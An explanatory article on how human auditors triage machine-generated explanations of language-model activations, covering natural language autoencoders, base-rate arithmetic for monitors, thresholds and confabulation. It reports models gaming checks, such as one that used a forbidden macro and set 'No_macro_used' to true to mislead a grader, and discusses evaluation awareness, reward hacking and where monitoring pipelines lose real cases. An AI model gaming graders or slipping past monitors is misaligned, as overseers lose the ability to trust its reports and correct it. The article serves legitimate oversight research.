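# Alert fatigue and triage in the human review of machine-generated explanations of AI models

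## What auditors of model explanations are asked to read

Researchers have begun to train language models that describe, in ordinary English, what is going on inside other language models. Auditors, who work for a developer or an outside institute, check a model for dangerous behaviour, usually before its release. They read these descriptions for things that the model's output does not show, such as a plan to get round a restriction or signs that the model has taken its situation for a test. The tools produce far more text than people can read, and nearly all of it is harmless. Hospital staff and computer security analysts have long faced a similar stream of automatic warnings, most of which need no action. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many that needed no action. Triage is deciding which items people review, in what order and how carefully.

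### Activations, and why people want them in words

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, since they encode a great deal about what the model is doing but nobody can read this information directly from the numbers.

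Older tools extract some of the information in a model's activations. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for one property, such as whether a statement is true. But somebody has to think of the property first and train a probe for it. An explanation in English can be about anything, including things no auditor had thought to look for.

Demand for machine-generated explanations has grown because what models write is becoming a worse guide to their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

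A case from the audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows what auditors hope to gain from reading explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task whose instructions forbade macros. The model used a macro anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true in its script. An auditor with only the transcript (the full record of one session, including the model's actions and written reasoning) could see that the claim was false but would have to guess why the model had made it. The English descriptions of the model's activations contained explicit reasoning, absent from its output, about using the variable to mislead a presumed grader.

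*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes the method as common in pre-deployment audits. It also mentions that the method was used during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where it turned up cases of apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output had mentioned.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder, a tool Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two models that both have the same architecture as the model under study (the target).

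The verbalizer turns an activation into a text explanation. It receives a fixed prompt asking for four or five short snippets that describe the activation. The prompt has one reserved slot, where the rescaled activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer has access only to that activation, not to the transcript.

The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation, without the original activation, and produces a list of numbers. The explanation counts as good if that list is close to the original activation.

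Training lowers the average distance between the two. Write $h$ for an activation, $z$ for an explanation that the verbalizer $AV$ produces for it, and $AR(z)$ for the activation that the reconstructor builds from the explanation. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

that is, the squared distance between original and rebuilt activation, averaged over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each.

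The verbalizer and reconstructor do badly at this if they start as plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, describe what a language model would probably be attending to at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

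Joint training then begins. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. Each explanation the verbalizer writes receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is lower, and training makes the better-rewarded kind more likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start, which is important because nothing in the loss requires readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up.

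The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A system that ignored its input and always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start alone gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

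A score of 0.7 means that the remaining error is 30 per cent of what the constant guess would give, not that the explanation is 70 per cent true. The score compares lists of numbers and does not check any claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a text can be enough to pick out an activation and still misdescribe it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) adds that training never compares a true account with a false one. Explanations do contain confabulations, which are false claims that read as plausible.

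The explanations are odd to read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test on a small open model, prints an explanation for a passage about strength training that breaks off partway through the word "exercise". The explanation opens with "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing", then describes the unfinished sentence, and ends with guesses about how the broken word might continue. Explanations for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 follow the same pattern. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, one set of snippets covered the genre, then the likely joke, then several candidate endings, many mentioning a rabbit (the model did go on to rhyme with "rabbit"). Each explanation covers a single token, and the next token's explanation often repeats part of it in other words. The writing also gets worse as training goes on, because the verbalizer gets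 no reward for good prose.

### Oracles and written reasoning

An auditor who already has a question can use a different kind of tool. *LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues (2024), introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose models for it. The auditor chooses one or more activations and writes a question, such as "What is the secret word?" The prompt to the oracle holds one placeholder for each activation. At an early layer of the oracle, the method adds each activation $v$ to the numbers $h$ already in its placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

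$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers in words, which it learns to do from about a million examples with known answers. Some examples are questions about instructions the target had received, some are yes-or-no classifications, and some require the oracle to give the text just before or after the activation. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model.

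Oracles and autoencoders differ in how much an auditor has to read and what the auditor might miss. An oracle gives one answer per question, so the auditor controls the amount of reading. But it will not answer questions nobody knows to ask, as Anthropic concedes in its summary of the oracle work. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The autoencoder's explanations contained references to Russian long before the reply began, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they could have thought of a question that would have led them to this finding. An oracle can also base a guess on the question itself. Its training does not teach it to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little information.

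Auditors may also read the reasoning that the target model writes as part of its output, on the way to an answer or an action. Each session has one stream of this reasoning, which a reader can follow like an argument, but it contains only what the target puts into words. In Anthropic's tests of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, a verbalizer's explanations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude had recognised a test, though Claude never wrote anything of the kind. In ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website, the figure was under 1 per cent. The verbalizer can be wrong, so the contrast between the two settings is better evidence than either figure alone.

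### How much there is to read

An autoencoder for a Claude model generates about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation. Assuming that a token is roughly three quarters of an English word and that an ordinary reading speed is 250 words a minute, each explanation is about 375 words long and takes about a minute and a half to read.

If an auditor asks for an explanation of every token at one layer, and each explanation is 500 tokens long, a 10,000-token transcript yields 5 million tokens of explanation, or 3.75 million words. At 250 words per minute, the explanations take 250 hours to read, more than six full working weeks, compared with half an hour for the transcript itself.

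The length of an explanation is the least certain input to this estimate. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers released for open models write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150, which reduces the 250 hours to 65. The notes that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the warm start had a limit of 150 to 200 words, so 500 tokens may also be an overestimate for Claude. The assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute is too fast, because people read easy prose at that rate and these explanations are dense and fragmentary. The estimate also leaves no time for checking claims against the transcript.

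Auditors can reduce their reading by asking for fewer explanations. The tests for signs that a model recognised an evaluation used explanations of fifty random tokens per transcript, which makes 75 minutes of reading. Bazzani and Mossing average the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and have the verbalizer describe the average. Averaging over many tokens can make a signal that lasts for a whole passage clearer, but it weakens a signal present at only one token.

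| What the verbalizer explains in a 10,000-token transcript | Explanations | Reading time at 500 tokens each | Reading time at 130 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 10,000 | 250 hours | 65 hours |
| Averages over 16 tokens | 625 | about 16 hours | about 4 hours |
| Averages over 256 tokens | 40 | 1 hour | about 16 minutes |
| Fifty sampled tokens | 50 | 75 minutes | about 20 minutes |

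An audit covers many transcripts, so even the workloads in the lower rows add up. Reading fifty explanations for each of a thousand transcripts would take 1,250 hours at the longer length.

Research on these tools has mostly avoided the problem by not using human readers. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations and had a language model judge every one. A person would need about fifteen working years to read them at the rate above. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on an automatic grader for evaluation awareness, and two of them checked it by grading 186 explanations by hand. That is a sensible way to validate a grader, but it doesn't show how well a person would judge explanations after reading ten thousand of them.

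### From transcript to decision

Software therefore has to do the first reading, and people see what it passes on. Suppose a developer has stored 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent, and in 100 of them the agent concealed something it had done. The prevalence, meaning the share of all items that contain what the reviewer is looking for, is 0.1 per cent.

Coverage is the share of all activity that any monitor examines. If the developer can afford to run a verbalizer on 20,000 transcripts chosen at random, coverage is 20 per cent, and about 80 of the 100 cases are out of reach before anyone has made a mistake. (It shrinks again inside each transcript: fifty tokens out of 10,000 is half of one per cent.)

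The first-stage monitor is the automatic system that reads the covered activity and flags some items for human attention. These flagged items are called alerts. The monitor can be a language model that grades explanations, or it can work without explanations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to collect its reward, directly from activations, using little enough compute to run at scale. A monitor's sensitivity, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of real cases that it catches. If it flags 16 of the 20 real cases within its reach, its sensitivity is 80 per cent. A false positive is a harmless item that the monitor flags. If it flags 400 of the 19,980 harmless transcripts, its false-positive rate is about 2 per cent.

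A second-stage filter, also automatic, then discards some of the flags or ranks them so that the most worrying come first. A human reader opens what remains and either dismisses each item or escalates it to someone with more time, expertise or authority to act. Triage happens at several of these points, including the ranking, whether or not anyone thinks of it as triage. An item ranked four-hundredth will not be read on a day when the reader gets through fifty.

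The losses at each step compound. Suppose that 16 of 100 real cases are covered, the filter keeps 14 of those, the reader recognises 10, and 9 reach someone who acts. Each step after coverage loses only a few cases, but 91 of the 100 lead to nothing. Most of the loss in this example comes from low coverage, and a more alert reader would rescue at most four more cases. With full coverage, the same reader would matter much more. A developer has to measure each step separately to know where most cases are lost. The usual way to test the reader is to plant a known example in the queue and see whether the reader catches it.

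### What other fields can lend

No study appears to have measured how well people read these explanations in large volumes. The closest evidence comes from three settings where people already sort through large numbers of warnings. In hospitals, bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit, and a nurse decides whether to act. In security operations centres, software flags suspicious activity on an organisation's computer systems, and analysts sort the flags and escalate some of them. On large online platforms, software and users report posts, and moderators rule on them. All three settings produce far more items than staff can attend to. Most also have a way to find out later whether a warning was real, such as a patient's condition, a confirmed break-in or a second moderator's ruling, so researchers can count what people missed.

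An auditor reading an explanation has to decide whether any of its several claims amounts to a warning, whereas a nurse answering an alarm knows that one quantity has crossed a fixed limit and can check the patient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the auditor's decision hard even when writing instructions for their automatic grader. In a simulated blackmail scenario, they counted the phrase "this is a safety evaluation context" as a sign that the model had recognised a test. They did not count "2024-era AI assistant reasoning through tool availability and dataset access", which comes close but only describes the setting. Nobody can check these judgments against a right answer, because what the model had registered is not observable.

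Content moderation is the closest match to auditing model explanations, since moderators also read free text and judge it. Figures from hospital alarms are a weaker guide, because they can be used to infer how a reader's attention might fail, but not how often. An unanswered alarm can also show up in a log, whereas skimming leaves the log unchanged because the reader still opens and closes every item.

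## Why most alerts are false when the danger is rare

Even if a monitor catches nine in ten dangerous transcripts, nearly all of its alerts can be false when such transcripts are rare. The share of flagged items that are real cases is the monitor's positive predictive value. A developer can measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate on a test set, but the positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are real cases, which is usually much higher in test sets than in ordinary use.

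### Bayes' rule for alerts

Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate. A fraction $\pi s$ of all transcripts are real cases that the monitor flags, and a fraction $(1-\pi)f$ are harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. Dividing the real flags by all the flags gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given a real case into the probability of a real case given an alert.

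Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 contains what an auditor is looking for, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. A million transcripts then include 100 real cases, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 39,996 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, so about one alert in 445 is real.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | One real case in about |
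|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 90 | 39,996 | 445 alerts |
| 100% | 4% | 100 | 39,996 | 401 alerts |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 12 alerts |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 21 alerts |

Perfect sensitivity barely helps, because the false alarms come from harmless transcripts, which outnumber the real cases ten thousand to one. A monitor that misses half the real cases but has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent gives its readers a queue with a much higher proportion of true alerts.

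These values are invented, except for the 4 per cent, which comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. That figure only illustrates the arithmetic here, because a monitor looking for concealment could err much more or much less often.

Even in the first row, an alert is strong evidence. The rule is easier to see in odds:

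$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{alert})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{alert})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{s}{f}.$$

The alert multiplies the odds that a transcript is harmful by 0.9/0.04, or 22.5. This raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:444, so the transcript is still almost certainly harmless.

Tests of AI monitors show the same effect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied software that looks for agents acting on instructions an attacker has planted in their tools' output. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples in the eleven published evaluations they reviewed. Their own simple detector scored a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88 per cent of the time, but they calculated that it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of sessions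 were attacks. At 0.1 per cent, one alert in 250 would be real.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on the kind of harmless material being screened. The same detector flagged 12 per cent of plainly benign sessions but 39 per cent of harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At 2 per cent prevalence, 11.7 per cent of alerts would be true if all the harmless sessions were plainly benign, and 3.9 per cent if all were easy to mistake for attacks. Model audits also contain confusing material, and both of the coding transcripts flagged for evaluation awareness were conversations about designing evaluations. A developer that monitors its own AI researchers' sessions should therefore expect more false alarms than it would get from ordinary traffic.

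*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision (also called positive predictive value) of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failing agents, on a test set where 87 per cent of runs had failed. It calculates that at more realistic failure rates precision would fall to 0.25 if 5 per cent of runs failed and 0.06 if 1 per cent did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behaviour, corrects for this in its scoring by reporting precision at a stated base rate.

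### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm without considering how rarely the event it detects occurs.

The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of an imaginary site with a few dozen computers that logs a million audit records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58 per cent of alarms are true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent of alarms would be true, even if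 the detector missed nothing. Several of the real detectors whose results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the target of 1 in 100,000, though a few came close to it.

The same arithmetic applies to model audits, since it holds for any test with a yes-or-no answer. But the target of 1 in 100,000 does not carry over, because it depends on an assumed prevalence and on a guess that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false. Axelsson noted that nobody had tested that tolerance experimentally in intrusion detection, and took studies of plant operators to suggest that most people would lose faith in the system well before half its alarms were false. Neither the prevalence nor the tolerance is known for human review of explanations of a model's activations.

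In one respect, an auditor also has an easier job than a security officer, who has to deal with every break-in. All of the auditor's transcripts come from the same model, so one confirmed case of concealment may be enough to start an investigation. If a reader opened the 40,086 alerts in the first row of the table in random order, and always recognised a real case, they would reach the first after about 440 alerts on average, or nine days at fifty a day. If the million transcripts contained only one real case and the monitor flagged it, the reader would have to open about 20,000 alerts on average, which would take 400 working days.

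*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. But any policy requires deciding what counts as one item. Axelsson admitted he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by treating ten audit records as one event. For explanations, the choice of what to count as one item can change the false-positive rate fifty-fold.

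### Fifty explanations of one transcript

Suppose an automatic grader reads fifty explanations from each transcript, and a single suspicious one is enough to flag the whole transcript. If the grader wrongly marks a fraction $f_e$ of harmless explanations, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags is

$$f_t = 1 - (1 - f_e)^{50}.$$

If $f_e$ is 0.1 per cent, $f_t$ is about 4.9 per cent. In the example above, a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent meant that one alert in 12 was a real case. When that rate applies to each of the fifty explanations in a transcript, about one alert in 540 is real, if the monitor still catches 90 per cent of real cases.

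Torrielli and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether each explanation described deception, on transcripts where models either lied or told the truth. In replies that were not lies, the judge answered yes for 0.4 per cent of explanations with one target model and 0.6 per cent with another. In lying replies, the figures were 3.3 and 4.5 per cent. If one yes were enough to flag a reply, fifty independent explanations at those rates would flag 81 to 90 per cent of lying replies, but also 18 to 26 per cent of the others. If 1 reply in 10,000 were a lie, one alert in roughly 2,200 to 2,900 would be real. Unprompted lies may be harder to catch than these figures suggest, because with the second model, 86 per cent of the explanations judged deceptive came from transcripts in which the system prompt told the model to lie.

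Monitors of AI agents already use this type of rule. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that has a language model check whether each action an agent takes serves a goal the user did not set. One suspicious action flags the whole session. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on two benchmarks with two language models, and it flagged between 3.8 and 31 per cent of harmless sessions.

The formula overstates the problem for explanations, because their errors are not independent. The target model computes each activation from the token at that position and all the text before it, so neighbouring activations share most of their context, and a verbalizer may repeat the same false claim across a passage. Some errors also recur across models and texts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often a verbalizer mentioned a word that belonged to a different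 test model. Such mentions were rare except for "book" and "song", which turned up for many models. If the fifty tokens come at random from a transcript of 10,000, they are about 200 tokens apart on average, so a shared subject probably contributes more to repeated errors than adjacency does.

The monitor flags fewer harmless transcripts when errors cluster in the same transcripts. If the grader judged all fifty explanations of each transcript correctly or all fifty incorrectly, the monitor would flag only 0.1 per cent of harmless transcripts instead of 4.9 per cent. In an intermediate case with invented values, 1 per cent of harmless transcripts are about testing AI models, and the grader misjudges a tenth of the explanations in those and none elsewhere. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent per explanation, but the monitor flags about 1 per cent of harmless transcripts.

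Waiting for several suspicious explanations before raising an alert also prevents fewer false alerts when errors are bunched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, because they found that true claims recur more often than false ones. If errors were independent, requiring three suspicious explanations out of fifty would cut the share of harmless transcripts flagged from 4.9 per cent to 0.002 per cent. In the example with bunched errors, the share falls only from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent, because nearly every harmless transcript with one explanation graded as suspicious has at least three.

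The stricter rule also loses real cases. Torrielli and colleagues explained only the most promising 5 per cent of tokens in transcripts from models that were hiding a secret word. When an auditor needed one relevant explanation, this kept 96 per cent of the success rate of explaining every token, but when the auditor needed three, it kept 57 per cent.

### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to raise an alert. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from noisy evidence, separates this choice from how well the monitor distinguishes real cases from harmless ones. The theory applies equally to people, machines and the two working together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*.

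The best threshold follows from comparing expected costs. Let $L(x)$ be the likelihood ratio of a score $x$, meaning how many times more probable that score is for a real case than for a harmless item. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with score $x$ is real are $L(x)\,\pi/(1-\pi)$. Ignoring the item costs more on average than flagging it when these odds exceed $C_F/C_M$, so the monitor should flag the item if

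$$L(x) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The threshold rises as real cases become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 items is real and a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the two effects cancel and the threshold is about 1. The monitor should then flag any item that looks even slightly more like a real case than a harmless one, although only about 1 in 10,000 of the items right at the threshold will be real.

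This can be sensible when alerts go to another program, which processes the last alert as thoroughly as the first and uses the same small amount of computing on each. With human readers, $C_F$ is not constant, because every false alert takes time they could have spent on a real one.

Suppose the readers can open 1,000 alerts from the million transcripts. At the 4 per cent false-positive rate, 90 real cases sit among 40,086 alerts, and 1,000 picked at random contain about two of them. Now raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.05 per cent of harmless transcripts. If the scores of real and harmless items follow two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity drops to about 40 per cent. The readers receive 540 alerts, open them all and see 40 real cases. The stricter monitor is worse on its own and puts twenty times as many real cases in front of a person. (Sorting the 40,086 alerts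 by score and reading from the top would have a similar effect.)

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached a more general form of this conclusion from a mathematical model of an automatic monitor and a human operator who both receive noisy information. In their model, the pair did not perform best at the threshold designers usually chose, which gave the automatic monitor its own best balance of detections and false alarms. A designer could improve the pair's performance a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

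If cases are rare and readers can open $K$ alerts from $N$ transcripts, the false-positive rate has to stay below roughly $K/N$, which is 0.1 per cent in this example. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* likewise recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle.

More false alarms do not always make people perform worse. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a steering task. Among eighty aircraft, one version of the warning system made ten false alarms and ten misses, and another made sixteen false alarms and four misses. Pilots complied less with the second version, but their accuracy and steering improved. However, more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts,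 so 42 of the second version's 58 alerts were true. If only 1 in 10,000 aircraft were a real conflict, the same settings would produce about one true alert in every 5,200.

### What the whole process catches

One formula combines the losses at each step between transcript and decision. Let $c$ be the probability that any monitor examines the case. Let $s_1$ be the probability that the first-stage monitor then flags it, $s_2$ that the second-stage filter keeps it, $s_3$ that a reader recognises it, and $s_4$ that escalation leads someone to act. The overall sensitivity is

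$$S = c \times s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4.$$

With invented values of 50, 90, 80, 70 and 90 per cent for the five factors, their product $S$ is about 23 per cent. $S$ can never exceed the smallest factor.

If the developer chooses transcripts at random, $c$ equals coverage. If it chooses them by content, a real case may be much more or less likely to be chosen than the average transcript.

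A filter raises the share of real cases in the readers' queue but reduces sensitivity. Suppose it keeps 80 per cent of the real cases that the monitor flags and discards 97.5 per cent of the false alarms. Adding the filter lowers the overall false-positive rate from 4 to 0.1 per cent and raises the share of real cases in the queue from one in 445 to about one in 15. However, 18 of the 90 real cases that the monitor flagged never reach a reader.

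The formula does not assume independence, but each factor must be conditional, so the developer has to measure it on cases that got through the earlier steps. Rates measured separately can mislead. For example, a monitor that reads explanations might flag concealment that left no trace in the model's output. A filter that reads only the transcript would then find nothing wrong and discard the alert, even if it had done well on test cases with visible evidence.

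Repetition can make up for low sensitivity. If a model shows the same behaviour in ten transcripts and each has an independent 23 per cent chance of leading to action, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. But if a filter discards one transcript because it misclassifies the behaviour as harmless, it will probably discard the other nine too.

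## How the explanations themselves mislead a reader

A monitor or a person can judge an explanation as instructed and still reach the wrong conclusion, because much of what verbalizers write is false. An auditor loses time checking an alarming false claim. A bland explanation of an activation that held something dangerous can do more harm, because it gives nobody a reason to look again.

### Which claims tend to be true

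Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages like those in a model's training data, including one about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from the verbalizer's explanations, judged each one against the passage, and graded how specific it was. For example, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about theme, a claim that the text mentions a figure named Jungjong is about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail.

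Claims about themes were the most reliable. Independent researchers who later trained their own verbalizers report that, for Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent for entities and 24 per cent for details. At those rates, a reader who believes a name or a quotation will be wrong about three times in four. Most false claims were close to the truth. For example, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the dynasty, as a source in a passage that never cites it. The training method probably encourages such errors because the reconstructor only has to produce a similar activation, and the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty gives it most of the information it needs.

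Repetition is the other useful sign that a claim is true. The researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, probably because the passage's real subject affects every activation, while the verbalizer would have to invent the same false detail several times. Repetition is not enough on its own, since a verbalizer can also repeat a mistake from one token to the next.

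The reconstructor looks like a natural fact-checker. If deleting a claim makes the rebuilt activation worse, the claim was presumably carrying real information. On average, deleting true claims did hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to settle single claims. Denamganaï ran a stricter test on the reconstructor for one open model. It ranked the right explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim falsified, it ranked the original higher in only 60 per cent of 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors better than a coin toss. (The test treats the verbalizer's own text as the true version, so some of the originals may have been wrong too, which would lower the score.)

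All of these tests concern claims about the input text. An auditor can check such claims against the transcript anyway, and they rarely matter. We can only guess whether the reading rules also work for claims about what a model believes or intends.

### Why training leaves the false claims in

The rate of false claims in the Claude verbalizers stayed roughly flat with further training, though it should have fallen if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained verbalizers for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved.

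They also examined the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model rated 76 to 93 per cent of the verbalizers' claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. This probably overstates how many were false, because a correct report that a model was planning to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared in the text. But many errors were plain. One source text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

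The same explanations were still informative, since a language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Training had produced wording that was mostly untrue but useful to a reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Many different activations $H$ could lead to the same explanation $z$, and the reconstructor has to answer with a single list of numbers $u$. If all activations have length 1, then $\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot H$, and the lowest average error it can reach is

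$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with $z$. Nothing else about them affects the best possible score. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that truthfully says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best possible error is 2, the same as with no explanation at all. Meanwhile an invented name earns a reward whenever it moves the reconstruction closer to the target.

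Flow-NLA, an alternative to the usual training, adds noise to the activation and rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor remove it, which gives credit for ruling things out. With this method, 61 to 73 per cent of claims on the three open models were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84 per cent under the usual training. Despite the improvement, a reader would still have to distrust most of the text.

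In a harsher experiment, the independent researchers mentioned above warm-started a small verbalizer on deliberately implausible descriptions, then trained it as usual. Fewer than 1 per cent of its claims were plausible, yet it explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a normal verbalizer.

### A mention of deception

During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output and told the model to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and never mentioned the discrepancy.

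Some of the explanations referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. The researchers therefore thought the model was registering a mismatch, not carrying out a plan to deceive. Other explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later returned to that stored answer. An auditor who stopped at the references to deception could have reported that the model misleads users about results they cannot check.

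They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much a model's internal features contribute to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's final answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The graph is good evidence for where 491 came from, but weaker evidence that the model did not intend to deceive, because a model hiding the mismatch could have taken 491 from the same place. The conclusion about intent depends on the timing of the references, which comes from the verbalizer. An auditor who had only an explanation of the answer token could not have seen that timing.

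### Claims about what the model believes

Researchers who have no right answers to check explanations against can still change the model's situation and see whether the explanations change with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs in the explanations that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They derived a direction from prompts that announced a test. In six evaluations, the signs became more frequent when they added this direction to the model's activations and less frequent when they subtracted it. In eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to be more realistic. The signs became less frequent or stayed as frequent in every one, though several of the differences were within noise.

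Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way. The objection matters most to someone reading a single transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure for comparisons, and warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean the model believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time.

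### What an explanation leaves out

A confabulation is at least on the page, where someone can doubt it. Omissions are harder to notice.

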